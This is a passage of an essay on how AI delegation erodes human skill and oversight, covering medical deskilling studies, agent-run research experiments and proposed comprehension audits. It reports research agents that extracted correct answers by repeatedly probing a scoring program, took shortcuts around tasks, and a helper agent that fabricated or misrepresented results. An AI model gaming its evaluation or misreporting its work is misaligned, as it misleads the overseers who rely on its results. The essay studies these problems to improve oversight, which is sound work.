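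*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a prospective trial in Norway that found no loss of skill. (Mori also worked on the Polish study.) Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a rougher measure than how often they found an adenoma.

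| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish doctors, adenomas | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Experienced Norwegian doctors, polyps | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced Norwegian doctors, polyps | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors' higher rate at the end disappears after adjusting for the patients they saw. Given the statistical uncertainty, the experienced doctors' final rate could be anywhere from roughly 23 to 31 per cent, so a drop as large as the Polish one is unlikely, but a smaller one is plausible.

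Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If expecting help makes people look less carefully, the effect could vanish once they know no help is coming. That would be a lapse of attention, which is easier to reverse than a lost skill. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also have had little to lose, since AI hadn't improved their results and some may have mostly ignored it.

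A study by Okumura and others, which Pedersen and colleagues discuss, counts against the first explanation. It found no decline in doctors' unaided detection over three years in which they kept using AI for other patients, although ordinary learning over that time could have masked a loss. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) even reports better results in later colonoscopies from doctors who had trained with AI, but it studied only six doctors.

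There is weak evidence that experts lose an established skill within months, and stronger evidence that beginners learn less when AI does the work for them. We can't infer much from either about programmers or researchers after several years of delegation.

### Expertise in 400,000 coding sessions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) suggests that human skill still matters when people use AI tools, so losing it would matter too. The company analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it.

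Claude rated each user's expertise in the task from the transcript. Whether the session had succeeded was judged in a separate reading, and Anthropic counted a success as verified only if there was firm evidence, such as passing tests. Novices had a verified success in 15 per cent of sessions, and users at intermediate level or above in 28 to 33 per cent. When a session ran into trouble, novices reached verified success 4 per cent of the time and experts 15 per cent. Novices gave up in 19 per cent of these troubled sessions with no code written, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for everyone else.

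These figures allow for differences in the type of task, its value and the user's broad occupation. But both ratings come from the same transcripts. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly for other reasons could make the user look like a novice. Anthropic also couldn't see whether anyone used the resulting code.

The useful expertise was mostly knowledge of the problem, not of programming. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34 per cent of the time, and people in other jobs did so 29 per cent of the time. Anthropic gives the example of an accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a script must enforce, and notices when it mishandles an unusual case at the end of the month. This supports Drexler's view that people can guide work they don't take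 part in. The accountant can say what the script should do and catch some of its failures, but she probably can't explain why the code works or repair it herself.

Most of the benefit came from being competent, and going from intermediate to expert added little. A company may therefore not need every engineer to remain an expert, as long as enough of them can recognise a wrong answer. But each instruction from an expert set off about 12 actions by Claude, compared with 5 for a novice, so the people who direct the tool best may also get the least practice per task. The study didn't follow individuals for long enough to show whether their expertise faded.

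### Practising without the tool

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impractical. She did not test either idea. A software team could create a simple simulator by restoring an old version of a program with a known bug and asking an engineer to find the bug without AI. Errors are a sensible place to start because Shen and Tamkin saw the largest gap there.

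The exercise should use a different kind of bug each time. Bainbridge warned that nobody can simulate a fault they haven't thought of, so training has to teach general ways to track down problems instead of fixed responses. She also thought the most reliable systems might need the most training, because their operators rarely have to step in. If so, a team should practise more as its AI tools improve, though it will probably be tempted to cut back.

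Working without the tool some of the time may not be enough. The Polish doctors did almost half of their later colonoscopies without AI, and their detection rate still fell. If AI caused the fall, regular unaided work did not prevent it, but if the patients had changed, we can't tell from the study whether practice helps. Either way, ordinary work gives a doctor little feedback on what she missed, while an engineer looking for a known bug soon learns whether she found it.

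### Explaining a change before accepting it

A team can also require engineers to explain a change before they accept it. The engineer closes the AI tool and writes down what the change does, why it works, where it might fail and how she would modify it. She then checks her answers by running the code or making a small edit.

This remedy has the most evidence behind it, though all of it is indirect. In all three sets of experiments, people who sought explanations learned more, but they had chosen to seek them, and they read the assistant's explanations instead of producing their own. In Shen and Tamkin's study, only two people had the assistant write code and then asked about it, which was the pattern most like this remedy. A proper test would randomly assign engineers to explain changes or just accept them, then measure how well they could repair the code a month later.

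The requirement takes time, and an engineer with dozens of changes to review can't meet it for every one. She can save it for code that people would have to repair in an emergency. For a beginner, it makes sense to ask for explanations much more often, because the work is also her training.

### Taking turns at hands-on work

An engineer can also spend a few weeks writing one part of a program by hand, then swap with a colleague. None of these studies tested rotation, but the argument for it is that short exercises can't teach everything. Plant operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, and Bainbridge noted that someone called in suddenly lacks that understanding. An engineer who has recently worked in a part of the program already knows what depends on it and what has changed.

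Teams that use narrow optimizers can take turns doing the tasks around the search. One person might write the next evaluator without AI help, and another might simplify the winning program by hand, as Chen and colleagues did with Lion. They can leave finding better programs to the search, as long as they keep doing the parts that show them how the programs work and how the evaluator can go wrong.

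Rotation slows a team down. A company that counts merged pull requests, like the one that told its engineers to double them, would record the slowdown as a loss, so a manager has to exempt people from the target while they work by hand. Engineers may not need much persuading to do this work. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the plant to manual control.

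## Judging research that an agent planned, ran and wrote up

An engineer who has kept her skills can run an unfamiliar program and see whether it works. A research finding is harder to judge, because anyone who accepts it also accepts the choices behind it. Suppose an agent reports that a new training rule gives 1 percentage point higher accuracy than AdamW. The agent decided that training rules were worth studying, how carefully to tune AdamW for the comparison, which failed runs to leave out, and whether to call the result a general improvement or specific to one dataset.

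The reported figure doesn't reveal any of these choices. Training results vary with the random numbers a network starts from, perhaps with a standard deviation of half a point. If the agent trains a network with its new rule from 20 different starts and compares the best result with a single run of AdamW, the new rule will look about 0.9 points better on average even if the two are equally good. Someone can spot this from all 20 results but not from the best one alone.

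### When a score is enough

Two studies from 2026 gave agents problems that people had also worked on. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues judged both the agents and the people by a score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues had no such score in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, so they asked the people who had originally studied the questions to grade the agents' papers. The table covers both studies and two other cases from 2026, Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch program and OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics manuscripts.

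| | People direct each step | Agents choose the steps |
|---|---|---|
| A score or proof checker settles the result | Two Anthropic researchers tune known methods by hand | Anthropic's agents work on the same problem; autoresearch; OpenAI's manuscripts with formal proofs |
| Somebody has to judge the result | Researchers write two papers for a leading AI conference | Agents write papers on the same two questions; OpenAI's manuscripts without formal proofs |

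The agents did far better than the two researchers on the scored problem, but the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers on the two questions without a score.

An agent that works towards a fixed score is partly a narrow research optimizer, but it also decides what to try next and how to interpret each result. In AlphaEvolve, scores mostly determine both.

### Experiments that last five minutes

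Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch in March 2026. A person writes instructions in ordinary language, and an agent edits the code that trains a small language model. Each version trains for exactly five minutes, according to the website Garry's List. The score is the number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of unseen text. The agent keeps changes that lower the score, and can run about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight.

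According to the blog VibeCodeHQ, Karpathy left the agent running for about 48 hours and it found roughly 20 improvements, all of which also helped a model with twice as many layers. The larger model is a good test because the search never used it. The edits are also easy to study because a person can read all 20 and remove them one by one to see what each contributes, as Chen and colleagues did with Lion.

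The time limit affects which ideas the agent keeps. A change that slows learning at first but gives a better model after a week of training will fail every five-minute test. According to Fortune (2026), Karpathy claims that agents can work this way on any metric that is "reasonably efficient to evaluate", or that has a substitute that takes less compute, such as training a smaller network. Somebody still has to check whether the substitute predicts the result they care about, which was the main disagreement over Google's chip layouts.

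### A weak teacher and a strong student

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Researchers study a small version of this problem by having a weak model teach a stronger one. The weak model labels examples, often wrongly, and the strong model has to learn the task from those labels. The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

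If the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time and the student would reach 80 per cent with correct labels, a method that gets the student to 75 per cent scores 0.75.

Wen and colleagues used two small open models to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a best score of 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings and code. They reached 0.97 after a combined 800 hours, which cost about $18,000.

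People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, but the agents designed every experiment. The researchers also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction to start from. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas and ended with a lower score. More detailed guidance made the agents do worse. In early trials, a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing pushed them into full experiments before they had run a small test of whether an idea made sense.

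The agents' score is less impressive than it looks beside the researchers' score, because the researchers were tuning existing methods while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit answers to the scoring program as often as they liked, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test.

Some agents went further and extracted the correct answers. An agent would submit its predictions, change its answer to one example and submit again. If the score rose, the new answer was right. The agents did this for the five examples they were least sure of. Others tried many random starts, picked the model that happened to score best and used it to train the next one. In two other tasks, on mathematics and programming, agents avoided the problem altogether, for example by running code to see whether it worked instead of learning from the weak teacher. Wen and colleagues had tried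 to make the tasks resistant to such tricks but predicted none of these.

They therefore tested two of the agents' methods from the chatbot task on mathematics and programming, allowing only changes to the settings. The best method worked on both, and the other worked only on mathematics. They also took a method that had scored 0.78 and tried it on the much larger Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which could easily be chance. The researchers suspect they didn't adapt the method well enough, but they report no other test at that scale.

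Anthropic has since repeated the approach on other problems. In August 2026, it reported that agents had found a way to make a small model less deceptive on a public benchmark (Anthropic, 2026). The method also did better in a separate audit using longer conversations, and on a model 4.5 times larger. These two results are stronger evidence than a high score on the original benchmark.

The agents' methods were understandable, at least to the people who ran the study. The method that scored 0.78 estimates how often the teacher is wrong on each kind of example, using clues such as the teacher's confidence and whether the student's own first guess agrees with the teacher. It then corrects the labels, trains the student on them and repeats the process. Wen and colleagues say that understanding and checking such methods took them far less time than thinking of them would have. But they expect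 that agents that work only for a score will eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify, and they suggest training agents to be easier to follow.

### Seven hundred manuscripts in one day

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts form 372 families, each of which may contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. An average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

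Lean, the proof assistant behind LARK, can check some of this work. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have formal versions. If each family has one main result, about 156 results have formal versions and about 216 depend on human readers to check them.

As with LARK's versions of the PyTorch references, Lean can't check that a formal statement means what its author intended. To formalize the claim that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by 2, the writer should state that, for every number *N*, there is such a pair larger than *N*. If the writer leaves out "larger than *N*", the numbers 3 and 5 are enough to prove the statement, and Lean will accept the proof. A statement's assumptions can also contradict each other, in which case anything follows from them. Lean's definitions can also give a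 statement a meaning the writer didn't intend. For example, 3 − 5 equals 0 if the writer has declared both as natural numbers.

A mathematician therefore has to compare the formal statement and the definitions it uses with the claim in the manuscript. This usually takes much less work than checking the proof, but it requires someone who knows the subject. She also has to find out whether the result is new. A valid proof doesn't show where its ideas came from either. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that two mathematicians accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas in an earlier proof about fluid flow, and that OpenAI denies the accusation.

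Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, assumptions or citations. Those 17 are about 2 per cent of the total, but people had had only a day to look for errors, so the true share is probably higher.

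The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported at the release that mathematicians had not confirmed the claims about famous problems and that reviewing such claims usually takes months or years. An independent group of mathematicians had advised OpenAI on how to publish the work but had not endorsed the findings.

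Some manuscripts are also hard to read. In the Information Age article, a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those solved. The colleague tried to read the paper and said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. This is one reader's opinion of one paper, but he was the kind of reader who could have explained it to others. Mathematicians may know that some of these results are true well before they know why, as with the four-colour theorem.

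OpenAI published the number of problems it had tried for its October release. It had not done so in August, when it announced ten results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, at a cost of less than $2,000 each. The programmer Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. The October release is still hard to examine from outside, because OpenAI summarised the model's reasoning for only 10 of the 372 families and, International Business Times reports, did not publish the prompts or name the model. The advisory group had asked companies to disclose both, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*.

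### Two papers that the original authors rejected

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research that can't be judged by a score or a proof checker. They used the main questions from papers that two groups had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to work on the questions, with $3,000 for running the model and extra money for GPUs. They could search the web and delegate work to other agents. The original authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

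One question was whether researchers can control a language model's personality by adjusting its weights, treating each trait as a direction in which the weights can move. The other was about models that predict from tables of data, such as medical records. These models become less accurate, without warning, when new records differ from the ones they were given. The agent had to use a model's internal workings to build an alarm that sounds when accuracy falls, but not when the data changes harmlessly.

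The authors gave the personality paper 2 out of 6, a rejection, and the alarm paper 1 out of 6, a strong rejection. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the alarm paper, found these faults:

- The agent had tried a few internal signals, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal could exist. Nguyen called this "proof by example".
- The alarm it recommended instead came from earlier research, which Nguyen knew well enough to recognise.
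- Its alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data but 0.60 on real ones, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.
- It had compared its alarm with its own version of a rival method, although the original code was public.

David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, objected to how the agent measured traits. The agent trained a model on text typical of a trait, such as cheerfulness, then counted how many of the model's words were on a list of cheerful words. A model could score well by picking up the vocabulary without changing in any deeper way. The agent had also chosen its five main traits by hand, and its results did not hold when it tested ten.

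Rerunning the code would not have revealed any of these faults, because the agents supplied a script that reproduced every result. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented any experiment. The agents debugged the GPUs and ran hundreds of experiments without help. Their literature reviews impressed both authors, who thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas.

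Kirgis and colleagues found from the agents' logs that the personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The alarm agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never tried a fundamentally different one, although it had more than 100 hours left. Each agent finished with over half of its model budget unspent.

The agents could send drafts to a separate AI reviewer that saw only the paper, and it never recommended acceptance. In its last review of the alarm paper, it objected, as Nguyen did, that six failed signals don't prove that no signal works. But the AI reviews mixed the fatal faults with many trivial ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Nguyen praised the paper's honesty about its limitations but still gave it the lowest score.

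The study covers only two questions. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach. The agents had to submit a paper, so they could not simply report failure. The core research team is known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself beyond human control, and acknowledges that this could have affected its judgment. A second run on the alarm question, using GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, had many of the same faults, so the faults probably weren't specific to one model. But that agent did find real data, and newer models may do better. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

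### What the companies say about delegated research

AI companies are already handing over much of this work. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development as of August 2026. Bodkin and colleagues quote Anthropic's definition of leading as "completing most of the task end to end from a high-level ask" while a person supervises, corrects the course and approves the output. AI at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work. Anthropic's September post on measuring the pace of AI development adds that Claude led under 1 per cent of the work in February, and that the company used its own models to make the ratings.

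Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can meet this definition without understanding the result. The graders in the study by Kirgis and colleagues would count as supervising, and so would a manager who reads only the abstract.

OpenAI reports that more than half of its agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). This shows that people are still involved, but not how much they understand. Someone may intervene because they spotted a flaw in the agent's reasoning, or just to tell it to try again after the program crashed. If interventions become rarer, it may be because the agents have improved or because people have stopped checking their work.

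Two people at OpenAI, both quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, suggest that some researchers have stopped reading what their models produce. Daniel Selsam, who barely looks at raw code, wrote in 2026 that researchers are "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research that models drive. A researcher known as roon, referring to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model, posted that people have "no choice but to ask another astra to read/use the outputs" of the first. He added that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. These are informal remarks, and roon doesn't say whether people stopped because the output became too long, too difficult or good enough to trust.

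### How to check an agent's finding

A judge can start by rerunning the main experiment on a clean machine with new random seeds. This catches invented results, missing files and lucky runs. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a helper agent had made up or misrepresented a result, though the main agent, which had been told to check, caught all of them. Rerunning also takes little effort, since the agent can supply the script.

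Next, she should test the finding on data the agent has never been able to score itself against. Another sample from the same source may not be enough. In Wen and colleagues' study, the shortcuts that agents found in the mathematics and programming tasks also worked on the harder test questions the researchers had set aside. The researchers recommend entirely new datasets. Limiting submissions helped only when they allowed about ten in several hundred hours, because with any looser limit the agents just used their attempts more carefully.

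She should then look at individual results instead of averages. For the personality paper, she could read 20 of the model's answers without seeing their scores, decide which ones sound cheerful, and compare her choices with the agent's word count. If the two disagree, more data will not make the finding valid. She should also check which runs the agent left out, and whether it tuned the rival method as carefully as its own.

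A list of failed attempts may be the most useful thing to request. It would have shown that the alarm agent's sweeping conclusion was based on six ideas and 14 hours of work. The list matters just as much when an agent reports success. Suppose a poor paper has a 10 per cent chance of being accepted at a conference. A company that submits ten such papers has a 65 per cent chance of at least one acceptance, and can announce that one without mentioning the rest. This is a real concern because conference reviewers are inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

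Agents record everything by default, including the dead ends that human researchers seldom write down. This gives a judge an advantage she never had with human colleagues, but someone has to read the logs. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, two team members led the log analysis and seven other people contributed.

These checks work best when the judge already has an opinion about what evidence would answer the question. Nguyen recognised borrowed methods because he had worked in the field, and both reviewers had spent months on the problem they were judging. Such a review takes days, which is why the study covered only two papers. A laboratory whose agents finish a paper every week would need many such judges, and if agents do all the research, fewer people will gain the experience needed to judge it.

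### Working with agents or leaving them to it

Weston and Foerster (2025), who both worked in Meta's AI research group, argue in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* that people should stay involved at every stage of research. They want developers to build AI systems that are good at doing research with people, from choosing problems to interpreting errors, and to create benchmarks and training data for that skill. They expect it to improve quickly once developers work on it, as coding ability did.

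Weston and Foerster give two main reasons for people and AI systems to do research together. The first is speed, since people and AI systems are currently good at different things and a joint team should find important new ideas sooner than either would alone. The second is safety, since an autonomous system may pursue a badly specified goal, and people who take part in each step have more chances to notice and change direction. Those people would also learn from the work, which Weston and Foerster consider part of its purpose.

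Those who favour full automation think people will mostly slow things down. Weston and Foerster quote one proposal for AI systems that design and run their own experiments and learn from the results. Its supporters accept that this gives people fewer opportunities to intervene and so requires a great deal of trust. Wen and colleagues argue more narrowly that safety research has more promising ideas than people to test them, so every hour agents spend on a well-specified problem frees a researcher to work on a vaguer one. They also doubt that research taste matters much if agents can try many different ideas cheaply.

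Anthropic adds that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that agents do this well. It also has some evidence that newer models have better judgment than older ones. The company collected 129 moments from early 2026 when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked various models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, preferred the model's suggestion 51 per cent of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64 per cent of the time for the best model of April 2026. This doesn't show that the models have better judgment than researchers, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researchers had gone wrong.

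Neither side has tested its main claim. Weston and Foerster argue for joint research but offer no experiment comparing joint teams with agents working alone. As Drexler predicted, people didn't need to direct each step on the scored problem, although a little human guidance at the start helped. The two rejected papers show that agents working alone did badly on open questions, but not that a joint team would have done better. Someone could test that fairly easily by giving agents the same two questions and letting one of the original authors talk to them for half an hour a day. An author who read the log on the first evening would probably have told the personality agent to keep exploring. If that short conversation were enough to produce an acceptable paper, the case for joint research would be much stronger.

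Until then, a director can reasonably let agents work alone when she has a score that is hard to cheat and new data for a final test. For an open question, she should at least see the plan before the main experiments begin, and again whenever the agent is about to drop its most ambitious idea. Both agents in the study dropped theirs within the first ten hours.

### Whether understanding is lost only under agents

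People can lose their understanding of what is built even when they, rather than agents, make the research choices. Thompson designed his own experiment and still couldn't find his circuit's memory. The developers who doubled their company's output mostly chose their own tasks, while people reviewed a shrinking share of the changes.

People can also delegate the choices and still understand the result. Wen and colleagues could follow methods that agents had invented and tested, but two of them had just spent a week on the same problem by hand, and the judges of the two rejected papers had spent months on theirs. This fits the worry that guiding research depends on taking part in it, but neither study included people who hadn't first done similar work themselves, so we can't tell how much that experience mattered.

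Agents also make it harder to know why they rejected an idea. An AlphaEvolve user can usually see that the search dropped a program because another one scored higher. An agent may give up on a hypothesis because of a small experiment with a badly chosen dataset, and nobody will know unless they read the log. The person in charge may be able to explain the final method well without knowing whether the agent abandoned a better one early on.

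A fair comparison between people who delegate the research choices and people who make them would therefore need both groups to include researchers who had worked on the question by hand and researchers who had not. If the experienced researchers understood the result equally well whether or not they delegated, a laboratory could safely delegate as long as it had such people, but it would have to keep giving new researchers problems to work on by hand.

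## Testing whether the people responsible still understand

AI companies publish figures on how much code their models write and how often people step in to correct an agent, but nothing on whether those people could explain the results. A laboratory that wants to find out can collect indirect evidence with fairly little effort, or examine people directly, which takes much longer.

### What laboratories can count

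Chan and colleagues call the amount of oversight that research needs *oversight demand*. *Oversight capacity* is the amount an organisation could provide with its experts, their time and its monitoring tools. The *oversight gap* is the difference between demand and the oversight people actually carry out, which may be less than capacity. Suppose a team's work needs 100 hours of careful checking a week. The team has time for 80 but spends only 50, because a release is due. The gap is 50 hours, and hiring more reviewers wouldn't fix the 30 hours that the team had but didn't use.

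Automation can change the demand for oversight and the capacity to provide it. Demand falls if AI systems make fewer mistakes than people and rises if they make more. It also rises if progress speeds up, because each decision to train a new model may bring a bigger jump in what AI can do. Capacity grows if AI tools help people check work. Companies can also monitor agents continuously, which human employees would be unlikely to accept. But capacity shrinks if companies respond to automation by employing fewer researchers. The time that automation saves can also widen the gap between demand and capacity if researchers use it to make models more capable, which creates more to oversee.

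Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics rather than estimating the total demand for oversight, because people disagree about how much delay and expense it is worth. Two of the metrics come closest to measuring understanding.

One measure is how researchers spend their time. Software would sort the activity on their screens into categories such as writing code, designing experiments and reviewing AI output. If a team's output doubles while its reviewing time stays the same, each result gets half as much reviewing time on average. But the software could count an hour with a file open as reviewing even if the researcher was at lunch, and it would miss an engineer who solves a problem on the walk home. Many employees would also object to having their screens monitored.

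The other metric is missed defects. A company takes a random sample of past AI-generated code changes and analyses, and records how closely people reviewed each one, any defects, how serious they were and when somebody found them. This is more informative than time use because it shows whether review catches anything. The comparison can mislead, though, since teams usually read their riskiest code most carefully, and that code may have more defects than code nobody read. To avoid this, a company could randomly choose which of a set of similar changes get a close review. It would still learn about some errors very late, especially in scientific analyses. The metric also doesn't measure understanding directly, since a program can be free of defects even if nobody can explain it.

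### Why asking staff is weak evidence

A company could ask its researchers whether they understand what they approve. Chan and colleagues include staff surveys among their metrics, but warn that people may stop reporting on tasks they no longer consider part of their job. For example, a researcher who stopped reading code a year ago may not think to mention it.

Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 shows how little a survey can establish. The company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research, and relied mainly on the answers of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several problems:

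- The key question was whether, with modest improvements to the software around it, the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", which meant anything below 50 per cent. Sixteen people who all thought the chance was 40 per cent would have given the same answers as 16 who thought it was 1 per cent.
- The survey told employees that their answers would help decide whether the model had reached a higher danger level. The key question came under a heading about capabilities "we don't expect to see".
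- Five people at first gave answers that implied more risk. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, but not the people whose answers implied less.
- METR had run trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity, and doubted from that experience that people judge such effects accurately.

One of the five never directly answered the question afterwards, and according to METR, Anthropic counted the missing answer as a no in its original report. METR considered the coarse answers and the doubtful accuracy significant problems, but considered the wording, follow-ups and small sample minor. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including months of public use without a credible report of the model automating a risky field of research.

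Anthropic was asking about a model rather than its employees' understanding, so the lesson applies only by analogy. But a survey about understanding would probably be even less reliable, because employees can watch a model fail, while people who misunderstand a program usually don't know it. They also have a reason not to admit approving something they couldn't follow.

### A minimum level of understanding

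Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that people should have to demonstrate their understanding. They want institutions to set a *cognitive integrity threshold* for each role, the least a person must understand to oversee AI-assisted work in a meaningful way. The person must be able to:

- find contradictions and unsupported steps in what the AI produces
- rebuild the reasoning behind it under time pressure
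- recognise when the work should stop and somebody else should decide

Being good at one of these doesn't make up for being unable to do another. An engineer may know exactly how a payment program works and still fail to notice that it has started handling a currency nobody tested.

The threshold for understanding is lower than the skill needed to do the job by hand. Programmers must know what the program assumes and how it can fail, but they don't have to memorise the rules of the language. Doctors must be able to list the plausible diagnoses and notice when the evidence conflicts, even if they use AI to diagnose patients.

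Lin and colleagues suggest tests that people take without AI help. A programmer might look for a bug that an examiner has planted, or trace the cause of a past failure. A doctor might review a patient's chart that contains deliberate errors. If people do poorly, the institution can change how they work with the AI, add a second reviewer or give the responsibility to someone else.

Lin and colleagues also claim that oversight tends to collapse suddenly once understanding falls below the threshold. They reason that in ordinary work AI makes up for what people don't know, so nobody notices the loss until something unusual happens. That would explain why an institution discovers the problem suddenly, but the understanding itself may have faded gradually. Lin and colleagues give no measurements that could settle this. They also don't say where the threshold lies for any particular role, so examiners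 would have to use their judgment to set a pass mark.

### An oral examination without AI

Bodkin and colleagues turn this idea into a procedure for AI laboratories. In their *comprehension audit*, which resembles a thesis defence, the people responsible for a piece of research explain it to specialists.

The auditors first select a *contribution*, a piece of work that changes the company's products or beliefs, such as a new way of training a model or an experiment and its conclusions. One contribution may include many pull requests or hundreds of agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is responsible for it, however much of it AI did. Auditors choose some contributions because they are important or unusual, some because, judging by the records, nobody seems to have looked at them closely, and some at random.

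The auditors then study the code, experiments and decision records without telling the team. They can drop a contribution that turns out to be low-risk or that people clearly understood, unless they selected it at random. Otherwise they call a meeting at short notice. Bodkin and colleagues don't specify how many days' notice to give, only that it should be too short for the team to make up for what it doesn't understand. If the team misses the deadline for the meeting, the contribution goes on hold until the meeting is held.

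The meeting might last up to 90 minutes. The laboratory decides who attends, but the auditors can also call in others who did a substantial part of the work. The contributors may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse them or compose answers. They must also say if they learned something only after finishing the work. Nobody has to know everything, as long as at least one person can explain each important aspect. How deeply they must understand it depends on the subject:

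| Required depth | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | The design, how the code behaves, and how the team made its decisions |
| Familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited | Why a neural network behaves as it does, which specialists often can't explain either |

The auditors grade the contribution as a pass, a conditional pass with a deadline for improvements, or a failure. A single critical gap is enough for a failure. After a failure, the laboratory must pause every release that depends on the contribution, including internal ones, until the team shows the auditors that it has fixed the problem. An appeal doesn't lift the pause. If part of the laboratory fails repeatedly, that part loses permission to release anything and must withdraw the affected releases. Managers may not discipline individuals over a failure, because that would give people a reason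 to hide what they don't know.

Bodkin and colleagues give a fictional example, which they had an AI model draft and then edited. A team has built software that runs many training experiments, scores the resulting models and passes the best one to other teams. The team leader describes the design well. When an auditor asks what happens if a run stops early, the leader says the software leaves it out of the ranking. The auditor asks to see where, and a colleague opens the file and finds that the software fills in each missing measurement with the median of the completed runs. An unfinished run could therefore beat finished ones on measurements that were never taken, and nobody in the room knows whether that has happened. The team fails, even though people had reviewed every pull request and the program had passed its automated tests.

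### How many audits are enough

The arithmetic is the same as for random tests of a kernel. If a share *f* of all contributions would fail, the chance that *n* randomly chosen audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

Suppose a quarter of contributions would fail an audit and the laboratory wants a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. The chance of finding none in *n* audits is 0.75ⁿ, which must be no more than 0.01, so *n* must be at least ln 0.01 ÷ ln 0.75, or 16.008. The laboratory therefore needs 17 audits, which Bodkin and colleagues consider a modest number for three months.

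They assume that auditors recognise every failure. If auditors recognise only a share *r*, each audit reveals a failure with probability *rf*, and the formula becomes 1 − (1 − *rf*)ⁿ. With *r* at 60 per cent and *f* still at 25, *rf* is 15 per cent and the laboratory needs 29 audits. The difference matters even more when failures are rare:

| Contributions that would fail | Audits needed if auditors recognise every failure | Audits needed if they recognise 60% |
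|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 | 152 |
| 10% | 44 | 75 |
| 25% | 17 | 29 |

Seventeen passes in a row can occur even when a substantial share of contributions would fail. If 16 per cent would fail, auditors who recognise every failure would see 17 straight passes about 5 per cent of the time. Auditors who recognise only 60 per cent of failures would see such a run about as often if 27 per cent would fail.

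Auditors can also fail a team by mistake. If they wrongly fail 5 per cent of the contributions that people understand, 17 audits of a laboratory where people understand every contribution would still produce at least one failure 58 per cent of the time. A single failure therefore justifies a closer look but doesn't prove that the whole laboratory has a problem.

All these figures assume that auditors pick each contribution at random from the whole laboratory. If they audit several by one team, the results will probably be similar, so they will learn little about everyone else from the extra audits.

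### An evolved kernel and an agent's finding

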